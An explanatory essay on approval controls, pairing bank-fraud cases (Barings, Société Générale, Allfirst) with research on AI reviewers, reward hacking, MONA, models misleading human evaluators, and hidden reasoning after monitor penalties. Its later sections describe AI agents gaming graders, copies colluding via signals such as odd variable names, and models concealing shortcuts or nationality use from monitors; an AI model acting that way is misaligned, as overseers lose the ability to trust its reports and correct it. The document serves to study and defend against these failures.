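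Fewer prompts may leave a reviewer with almost nothing to catch, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Airports address this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss.

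A company could likewise plant bad requests among an agent's real ones, as long as the planted requests do nothing if approved. If a reviewer catches all of 30 planted requests, their true miss rate for requests of that kind is probably below 10%. The company should also count the sound requests the reviewer turns down, because someone who rejects everything would pass the test. It should keep changing the planted requests, since an agent may find a trick the testers have not thought of.

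## Requesters and reviewers with shared control or shared interests

From 1992, Nick Leeson was both general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore. The staff who settled his trades, kept the accounts and compared them with the exchange's records all worked for him, so he seldom had to persuade anyone in Singapore that his trades were sound.

The official account of what followed is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study, reproduces many of its figures and interviews. London allowed Leeson to carry out clients' orders and to do what Barings called switching. Futures on Japan's Nikkei share index traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson was supposed to buy on the cheaper exchange and sell the same amount on the other, earning a small profit whichever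 way the index moved. Instead, he bought on both. By the end of February 1995 he had bet $7 billion on the index rising and almost $20 billion on Japanese government bonds falling, while the whole bank had about $615 million of capital.

### Account 88888

Leeson hid these bets in account 88888, opened in July 1992. The Singapore office's system listed it as an error account, which brokers use to hold trades that contain a mistake until someone resolves them. The exchange's system listed it as a customer's account. Leeson had a computer consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London.

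He also used the account to invent profits. On 26 January 1995 he sold 16,276 Nikkei futures from his official trading account to account 88888 on the exchange floor, at 18,210. His settlement staff then recorded the sale as several smaller ones at an average price of 18,378. Each point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the extra 168 points moved 1.37 billion yen, or about $14 million, into the official account. Account 88888 took a loss of the same size. An ordinary trader could have made the sale but could not have told the back office to change its price.

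| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Total loss by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

From February 1993, Leeson had his staff cancel the account's balance with false entries at the end of most months and reverse those entries the next day, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of a later court case. So an auditor who looked only at the month-end balance saw zero.

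### Cash from London

The exchange required real deposits and daily payment of losses, which Leeson could not cover with false entries. He got most of the money from London. Barings had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of 1994 and sent another $835 million in the next two months. According to Hansard, the Chancellor told Parliament in July 1995 that nobody had independently checked the requests or compared them with Leeson's known positions.

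London could have made that comparison without Leeson's help. The exchange set deposits by a formula, and applying it to the positions he reported would have shown that he was requesting far more than they required. The requests also looked odd because, from November 1994, they were usually for a round sum, supposedly half for clients' trades and half for the bank's own. This meant that clients and the bank would have needed identical amounts on most days, which the official inquiry considered impossible. In February 1995 a settlements clerk from London discovered that a colleague in Singapore was told the total and made up the split.

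The group treasurer had noticed the even split but put it down to sloppy bookkeeping. He travelled to Singapore in October 1994 to ask about the trading, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995) reported this in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, drawing on the administrators' confidential documents. The treasurer did not go back until February. The sum that Barings could not match to any client or position grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million by 24 February 1995, two days before the bank collapsed.

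Senior managers thought much of the money was going to clients as loans. If they were right, the bank had lent clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, and its credit committee had never formally considered the loans. The Singapore office had only one outside client of its own.

The exchange wrote to the Singapore office on 11 January 1995 about a shortfall of roughly $116 million in account 88888. The regional operations manager let Leeson draft the reply.

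### Why Barings left the two jobs together

Barings' internal auditors had identified the problem five months earlier. In their report of August 1994, they called Leeson's two roles "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They wanted him to stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, approving the reconciliations with the exchange, and approving those with the bank's own accounts. The operations manager told them Leeson would stop immediately. He kept all four duties, and no senior manager in London checked.

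The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office. Management answered that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. That answer was reasonable for an office that merely matched purchases with sales, but such an office should not have been so profitable. By 1994, this one appeared to supply almost half of the firm's profit.

Leeson's managers had little incentive to question that profit. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after the bank had set aside another £102 million for bonuses. Recognising the £185 million that Leeson lost that year would have wiped out most of the profit and bonuses. His managers also disagreed about who was in charge of him. The two directors in Singapore thought he answered to London for his trading, and executives in London and Tokyo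 each thought the other office supervised him day to day.

A High Court judge was less critical of the joined roles. In a 2003 judgment on the auditors of the Singapore office, he found that small brokers there often had one person in both roles, and that this raised the risk of unauthorised trading only slightly. In 1992 the office only carried out orders for other Barings companies and their clients. Leeson began trading for the bank itself in 1993, which gave him much more to hide, but Barings did not reconsider his duties. The judge's view and the internal auditors' warning are therefore compatible, because a division of work that suits an office may no longer suit it when its business changes.

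The judge strongly criticized Barings for continuing to pay "without any serious attempt" to find out why Leeson needed the money, according to BCR's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*. Three-quarters of the final loss came in January and February 1995. Leeson could hide his losses in Singapore because he controlled the back office, but Barings in London could have stopped most of them by refusing to send cash it could not account for.

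### A trading assistant and a treasurer

On paper, Société Générale kept Jérôme Kerviel away from the checks on his trades. The assistant who worked with him belonged to the operations division and reported to a manager outside the trading desk. The assistant's duties included a first level of control over Kerviel, and other departments went to the assistant with their questions.

Yet the assistant entered almost 15% of Kerviel's fictitious trades, according to Société Générale. (The trades that the inspectors itemise come to 115 out of 1,062, or about 11%.) The assistant also posted seven valuation adjustments of more than €50 million each. When the middle office questioned a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel about it and passed on the answer unchanged. On 31 December he sent Kerviel an e-mail with the figure €1,464,129,513 in the subject line. The figure was within 2% of the hidden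 profit that inspectors later reconstructed, and they thought he could not have calculated it without knowing about the fictitious trades.

The inspectors suspected collusion but left the question to the courts. Investigating judges charged the assistant on 1 August 2008 with helping to enter false data. He denied any deliberate involvement, and the judges later dismissed the case against him (Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, 2010), so Kerviel stood trial alone. The bank's lawyer said the dismissal came at the end of August 2009 (quoted in *Trader faces trial over alleged $7B fraud*, Transparency International BiH, 2009).

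The assistant's job explains much of his conduct, even without a secret agreement with Kerviel. The job included entering trades at a trader's request, so the bank had asked the same person to enter what Kerviel told him and then to check it. Having a separate manager did little to make him independent of the trader he worked for all day. France's Banking Commission reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million, partly because the bank had not kept the units that made trades strictly independent of those that validated them.

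Fimat, a brokerage in the Société Générale group, also had a financial interest in Kerviel's trading. The average revenue of its index derivatives desk rose from €738,000 in 2006 to €2.2 million in the autumn of 2007, and Kerviel was one of the desk's big customers. Fimat opened an internal investigation, and the investigators suggested contacting Société Générale about the volumes. Fimat's managers thought this premature, and the investigation was still open when the bank discovered the fraud. The managers may have waited for the facts out of honest caution, but waiting also let Fimat keep a big customer.

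At Allfirst, the front, middle and back offices all reported to the treasurer, so he answered for both trading profit and the controls on it. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz found that he had allowed staff to weaken or drop key controls when the bank wanted to cut costs. In disputes between traders and the back office, he too often deferred to the head of trading. The back and middle offices had once reported directly to the head of trading. After a recommendation from supervisors, the bank moved them to the treasurer, who also needed trading profits.

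On 1 February 2002, the back office finally challenged the confirmations John Rusnak had forged for his bogus options. Rusnak's supervisor agreed that the documents looked odd, but warned that if Rusnak resigned, the loss of his profits would force job cuts in the back office. The staff kept trying to reach the supposed counterparties, and the fraud came to light three days later.

The investigators did not conclude that the treasurer knew about the fraud, and he was the one who ordered Rusnak's positions closed that January. They thought the back office, and perhaps the middle office, should have reported to the chief executive through the finance or risk department instead. Neither internal audit nor the risk-assessment group had ever commented on the reporting arrangement.

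### When a side deal pays

Economists have studied how a supervisor and the person supervised might collude against their employer. The standard starting point is a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. In it, an owner cannot see how productive a worker is and hires a supervisor to find out. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence and sometimes does not. He can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

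When a supervisor reports nothing, the owner can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the worker paid for the supervisor's silence. As the economist Faure Grimaud explains, the supervisor makes a side deal whenever it serves his own interests.

In a simplified version, suppose the worker gains *G* if the supervisor keeps quiet, and the owner pays the supervisor a reward *R* for evidence. Secret payments are awkward, so only a fraction *k* of what the worker gives up is of any use to the supervisor. The most the worker can usefully offer is *kG*, and a side deal pays when:

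*kG* > *R*

If the supervisor's silence is worth $100,000 to the worker and half of any bribe is lost in hiding it, the supervisor can gain at most $50,000 from a bribe, so the owner has to offer at least that much for evidence. If the supervisor also faces a 20% chance of later discovery and a $150,000 loss, silence costs them $30,000 on average, and a reward of $20,000 is enough. The owner pays the reward only when evidence turns up, but a supervisor who dislikes uncertain pay will want a higher average wage.

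The worker can also pay the supervisor not to check. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model. They find that the owner can ignore this kind of bribe if checking is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise the owner has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and for an empty one.

The model assumes that the supervisor is more calculating than most people and that nobody can forge evidence. In practice, a bank that paid its back office for every bad trade it reported might get many false accusations. The condition is still useful, because *R* was zero or negative in several of these cases. Allfirst's back-office staff heard that they might lose their jobs if they exposed Rusnak. When reporting a problem hurts the reviewer, the requester doesn't need to offer a bribe, so investigators who look for one won't find it.

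### Adding a second person in the laboratory

Many organisations rely on the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead. The obvious argument for it is that if 40% of officials would take a certain bribe when deciding alone, only 16% of pairs should take it when either member can refuse (0.4 × 0.4). This assumes that the two people do not influence each other.

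In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schickora tested the principle with a bribery game in which players acting as officials could take money for a favour that harmed others. Officials who decided in pairs behaved more corruptly than those who decided alone. Schickora also found that, in the partners' messages to each other, arguments about their own profit tended to crowd out arguments about the people they would hurt.

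*The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) found that pairs who shared the gains from lying appeared to lie more often than people working alone. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second participant saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported the result. If the two numbers matched, each person received that many euros. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match about 82% of the time. People who rolled and reported both dice alone claimed a match about 55% of the time. When a lie benefited only the other player, the figure was about 42%.

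These experiments undermine the arithmetic behind two-person approval, because two people who profit together can behave worse than one. The fall from 82% to 42% suggests that the shared payoff causes much of the harm. The experiments don't show that approval controls are useless, though. The participants risked no punishment, and in both games the second person shared the proceeds of a bad decision, whereas a bank clerk normally gains nothing by confirming a false trade.

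### AI systems that review AI work

Language models tend to rate their own answers above other models' answers, so a company that uses one AI model to check another's work may not get an impartial reviewer, even though the reviewer has no salary or colleagues. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested models on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But models also tended to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong, and the stronger models did so more. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

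In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Dipika Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that models judged actions such as code changes more leniently when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the same conversation than when the identical action appeared in a new one. Merely telling a model that it had written the action did not have this effect. An agent asked in the same conversation whether the work it just finished is safe is therefore a poor reviewer, and starting a new conversation for the review is an easy improvement.

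Starting a new conversation does not remove mistakes that both models would make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers would match a third of the time on questions with four options, and less often on questions with more. Errors were especially similar among models from the same developer, and also among larger, more accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved.

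Adding a second reviewer to an approval control helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad requests. Together they would miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10% if their mistakes were identical.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

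Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, so seeing the method seems to have influenced the agents more than learning that the reviewer would let it through. This is a problem for a company that relies on its reviewer's rejections to deter other agents, because they may have read how to write a false invoice by the time the reviewer rejects one.

Kerviel described a human version of this. He told investigators that when he became a trader in 2005, he saw colleagues placing small bets of their own, worth at most €2 million or €3 million. His superiors reprimanded him for his larger bet on Allianz shares that summer, then raised the amount he could bet within a day from €1 million to €5 million, according to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris. His account is self-serving, and one man's history is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

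Vaid's agents were doing tasks rather than reviewing them, so applying the result to reviewers is an inference. It would still be prudent to keep reviewing models from reading the agents' discussions with one another or other reviewers' past approvals.

### Telling a shared mistake from an agreement

When two AI systems both pass a bad request, they may have missed the same thing, or one may have covered for the other, and the logs could look identical in either case. Two copies of a model might not need to communicate to cooperate, because each can work out what the other would do. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues considered a model that hides a flaw in its code and a second copy that checks the code. The two could settle on a signal, such as an odd variable name, that tells the checker to stay silent. The researchers treated this as a worst case to defend against and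 did not claim that models were doing it unprompted.

A company can test whether the wording of bad requests affects whether a reviewer catches them. It takes requests that it knows are bad, has an unrelated model reword them, and gives the reviewer both versions. A reviewer that doesn't understand why a changed bank account is suspicious will miss both. If the reviewer catches many more of the reworded requests, it was responding to something in the original wording, which might be a signal or just a familiar style. The test can't distinguish between the two, but either is a reason to replace the reviewer. The company should use requests that the requesting agent wrote, because examples written by testers would lack any signal, and a colluding reviewer would correctly reject them.

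Shared scoring can produce the same result without any signal. Suppose a company trains a payments agent and its reviewing model together, and scores both on how many invoices get paid. Rejecting an invoice lowers the reviewer's score, so training will make it more lenient. This doesn't require either model to represent the other's interests, much as nobody had to bribe the back office at Allfirst.

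### Separate pay, separate managers, separate models

Each of these causes needs its own remedy, and a company may need several. A reviewer should not gain when the requester's action goes through. In a bank, this means setting back-office pay independently of trading profit and protecting back-office jobs when a trader leaves. For an AI reviewer, it means scoring the model on whether its approvals and rejections were correct, not on how many tasks get completed. The company can measure correctness using planted requests and a sample of requests that experts have examined.

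The reviewer's manager should not depend on the requester's results either. Allfirst's investigators wanted the two reporting lines to meet only at the chief executive. A company whose sales department runs a contract-writing agent could have its legal or finance department choose the reviewing model, write its instructions and receive its reports. Sales staff should not be able to change any of these. The Société Générale assistant shows that a separate reporting line is not enough by itself, so the reviewer should not take orders from the requester or do parts of the requester's work. Rotating staff and requiring them to take leave also make a private arrangement between requester and reviewer harder to keep up.

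When a reviewer cannot see a problem, the company needs a model from a different developer, preferably trained on different data, because better incentives will not help the reviewer notice it. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that switching developers will help less than one might hope, because strong models from rival developers share many errors. The company should therefore measure how much the models' errors overlap before choosing one.

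Suppose the first reviewer misses 100 out of 1,000 bad test requests, and a company is choosing a second reviewer. A candidate from the same developer also misses 100, including 60 that the first reviewer missed. A candidate from another developer misses 200, but only 25 of those are requests that the first reviewer missed. Although the candidate from another developer misses more bad requests on its own, choosing it would let 35 fewer get past both reviewers. It may also reject more good requests, which the company would have to count against it.

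An office's need for controls should be judged by how much money its staff can commit, rather than how much work it has. Barings' managers said there was too little work for a risk manager, but one person in that office could commit far more than the bank's entire capital. Small organisations will still object that they cannot afford all these controls. Allfirst's investigators thought that a small trading operation could never earn enough to pay for proper controls, and questioned whether the bank should run one. A cheaper option is to keep one check that the requester does not control, at the point where money is paid out. Barings could have checked Leeson's requests for money in London, using the exchange's deposit formula and the positions he had reported.

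## What training an AI on approval rewards

If a payments agent drafts 100 versions of a request and the company submits the one its reviewer rates highest, that version will usually be better than average. The reviewer will usually have overrated it too, because overrated versions are more likely to get the top rating. The more accurate the reviewer is, the more of the winning score reflects real quality.

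### The best of 100 attempts

Assume that each version's approval score is its true value plus the reviewer's error:

approval = value + error

Value and error each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 1. They are independent, so the reviewer is as likely to overrate a bad version as a good one.

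The variances of independent quantities add up, so approval has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 3.55. Value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of that score, about 1.77.

If value has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 4, approval has a variance of 5 and the winner scores about 5.61. A fifth of that score is value and four fifths is error.

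| Variance of error, if variance of value is 1 | Winning approval score | True value of the winner | Error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The less accurate the reviewer, the higher the winning score. A company that watched only approval scores would therefore prefer a reviewer with an error variance of 4 to one with 0.25, even though the first reviewer's winners are worth half as much. Halving the reviewer's typical error from 1 to 0.5 recovers nearly two thirds of the value lost to those errors.

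Under these assumptions, choosing by approval always beats choosing at random, which would give an average value of zero. Trying more versions raises value and error in the same proportion.

### Errors with a ceiling and rare large errors

That last result depends on how the reviewer's errors are distributed. Suppose each error is either +1 or −1, with equal chances. The variance is the same as before, but an error can now add at most 1 to a score. Because of that limit, the top score comes mostly from value, and more so as the search gets longer. The best of 100 versions scores about 3.25, with error supplying a little under a third. The best of 10,000 scores about 4.7, with error supplying about a fifth.

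Rare large errors have the opposite effect. Imagine a reviewer who judges 99 versions in 100 perfectly but adds 10 to the score of the remaining one because of a quirk in its wording. The chance that at least one of 100 versions has the quirk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Among 1,000 versions, it is above 99.99%. Any version with the quirk will beat all those without it, even if its true value is average.

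An expert who checked a random sample of this reviewer's scores would find 99% of them correct. But that figure applies only to ordinary requests, and an agent trained on approval doesn't send those. John Rusnak likewise designed his false trades so that Allfirst would exempt them from confirmation.

A request's value and the error in its rating may not be independent either. If polishing a request takes effort away from getting it right, the most overrated versions will tend to be worse than average. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises earlier work by Leo Gao and colleagues that found this kind of decline. They trained models against a learned imitation of a better judge. The scores the better judge gave rose at first, then fell as training continued.

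### From picking a winner to changing the agent

Picking the best of 100 versions leaves the agent unchanged, but reinforcement learning changes it a little each round, so a reviewer's consistent errors build up much more than random ones. When a tired reviewer misreads a digit, the mistake favours a different feature each time, and such mistakes mostly average out. But if the reviewer always likes long, confident notes, every round of training pushes the agent towards writing them.

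Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to explain evolution. They call any measurable property of an output a trait. For example, a payment note could score 1 if it mentions that the supplier changed its bank details and 0 if it does not. A round of training makes each possible output more or less likely. Call the ratio of its new probability to its old one *w*. Averaged over the old outputs, *w* is 1, and so:

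change in average trait = average of (*w* × trait) − average of trait = covariance of *w* and trait

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability and negative if they tend to lose it. Suppose half the notes mention a change in bank details, and one round of training multiplies the probability of those notes by 0.8 and of the others by 1.2. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5, or −0.1, and the share of notes that mention the change falls from 50% to 40%. If later rounds keep the same ratio between the two multipliers, fewer than 2% of notes mention the change after ten rounds.

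The equation can apply even when the reviewer doesn't care about the trait and makes no mistakes. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also included someone else's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested how far a wrong suggestion swayed the model by posing each of 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes.

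They also ran a simulation that kept the reward the same but varied how strongly a trait correlated with good work. Traits spread when they accompanied good work and declined when they accompanied bad work. So even an accurate reviewer can strengthen a bad habit, such as deferring to whoever wrote the request, if the habit accompanied correct answers during training. A trait that appeared in none of the outputs could not spread, so training cannot reinforce a trick the agent never tries.

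These results confirm the bookkeeping more than they show how common the problem is in large models. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to find and remove the pressures behind bad behaviour.

### Cheating in one step or several

Some reward hacking takes a single action. For example, an agent gains approval just by leaving the changed bank details out of its note. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two actions that bring no gain on their own. Rusnak's scheme was multi-step, because his false trades and the exemption from confirmation were each useless without the other.

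*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking because the multi-step kind is harder to catch. The early steps can look harmless and can weaken the check that would have caught the later ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches such schemes because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. At step *i*, it favours the action with the highest expected value of:

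*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent gets no reward today for asking the back office to drop a verification step, but dropping it lets the agent get a reward of 10 for a false request tomorrow. If γ is 0.9, asking today is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in training.

The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose breaks this link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It favours the action with the highest value of:

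*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the reviewer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Tomorrow's 10 no longer counts towards today's action. Asking to drop the check earns only the reviewer's rating of that request, which should be very low. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the reviewer in advance.

A theorem in the paper makes the claim precise. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An agent trained in the ordinary way also has an incentive to control later states and rewards. The proof uses a diagram of what influences what, in which no path leads from later rewards to the quantity that MONA training maximises.

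The theorem does not rule out an agent trying to impress its reviewer now, because the agent still has an incentive to control the current approval. It also covers only what training rewards, so a model that has picked up other aims elsewhere might pursue a long-term scheme anyway.

### A model that writes its own tests

In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to solve small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

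This arrangement makes it easy to cheat in two steps. If the problem is to tell whether a number is even, the model can write ten tests that all use even numbers. Every test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. The model gains nothing when it writes the narrow tests, but they make the second step, writing a program that passes, trivial.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same scores. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write narrow tests and programs that passed them. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests that it had not written. MONA led to a lower measured score but better programs. Models in both groups tried the cheat during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

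The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that the instruction probably affected what it tried.

In their loan experiment, the model rewrote made-up loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text alone. This experiment also had a monitor, which penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

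After ordinary training, the model made better decisions than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's decisions became much worse. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

### Should the reviewer see the results?

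The researchers also tried replacing the reviewer's forecast with a real result. They passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and approved the rewrite if the copy made the right decision. Nationality began to influence decisions again, even though the researchers were still rewarding only one step at a time. For MONA to work, the reviewer must judge whether a step looks sensible without learning how it turned out.

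This conflicts with the common advice to judge agents by results. An agent that flatters its reviewer today may disappoint the company next month, and including next month's results in its score would discourage the flattery. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed something similar, showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging by outcomes brings back the incentive for longer schemes, and they prefer to address flattery in other ways.

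Which side is right probably depends on whether the agent can influence how the company measures the result. Rusnak's bonus depended on a result he could falsify. Judging a payments agent by the company's bank statements and its suppliers' complaints seems reasonable if the agent cannot tamper with them, because it would then find it harder to fake good results.

### Costs and replications

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The practical advice is to make each step as large as the reviewer can judge accurately, so that the reviewer sees a whole scheme within one step.

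Training with MONA can also make an agent less capable. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, experts at first took one of its best moves for a blunder. A reviewer would have rated that move badly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues thought closer monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them. They offered it as preparation for models whose plans people cannot follow.

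The published follow-up that tests MONA most directly is small. It uses the paper's third experiment, in which an agent on a grid is supposed to push one block into a hole under a camera but can score twice by interfering with the camera. Using the original researchers' released data, Heath confirmed that the ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This checks the published numbers without rerunning the full experiment.

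Those MONA figures relied on a reviewer with perfect foresight, which no real reviewer has. Heath therefore trained a model to predict good and bad behaviour and used its predictions as the approval. The best version never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

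Farquhar and colleagues had more encouraging results with imperfect foresight. They added random noise to the approval in the same grid and let the agent plan several steps ahead to compensate. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning distance at which the agent did the task well without cheating. But random noise is easier to handle than errors that consistently favour the wrong behaviour.

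### When training made evaluators worse

In the selection arithmetic, the reviewer's accuracy is fixed, but an experiment with human evaluators suggested that training an AI on approval can reduce it. For the experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They used standard methods and did not try to make either model deceptive.

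For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Evaluators judging programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
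|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A prediction of how people would judge such answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions | A prediction of which chatbot replies people prefer | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers and programs were correct hardly more often than before training, so nearly all of the extra approval was mistaken. The evaluators in the first row had two answers to choose from and did worse than random guessing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after.

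After training, the models argued more persuasively for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs whose errors were harder to find. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

The models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is very little time to check an argument about a long passage. Evaluators with more time to search the passage would probably make fewer mistakes. The reward for programs was also crude, although it predicted the evaluators' judgements almost as well as one evaluator's judgements predicted another's. The result is most relevant to companies whose reviewers are in a hurry, as were many of the bank staff who questioned Jérôme Kerviel.

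Much of the later work concerns models that cheat automatic graders. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments the company had used for its real products. The model learned to cheat, then misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging work. In 2026 Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models. Those models learned to cheat consistently, but only some went on to misbehave more widely.

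### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some mention in it that they plan to take a shortcut. A developer might try to discourage shortcuts by penalising this reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

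In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

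If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. An engineer who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that training was fixing the problem.

In a comparable Google run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. But it was a small run that did not contribute to any product, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

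A model may leave a factor out of its text even when it isn't penalized for mentioning it. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still used nationality in its decisions without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

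### Training runs that went better

The same selection process can make good behaviour more common. In 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used realistic scenarios to reward a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the model also improved on several broader tests of good behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main results on one of OpenAI's openly available models, including on subjects not covered in training. Models from other developers improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

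Developers may also be able to repair written reasoning that has stopped being informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning helps to predict its own answer. This stage doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, so it avoids Google's mistake. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors for different reasons, including earlier training against a monitor. Researchers had created these faults on purpose, so the results don't show whether the method works on faults that arise by accident in a large commercial model.

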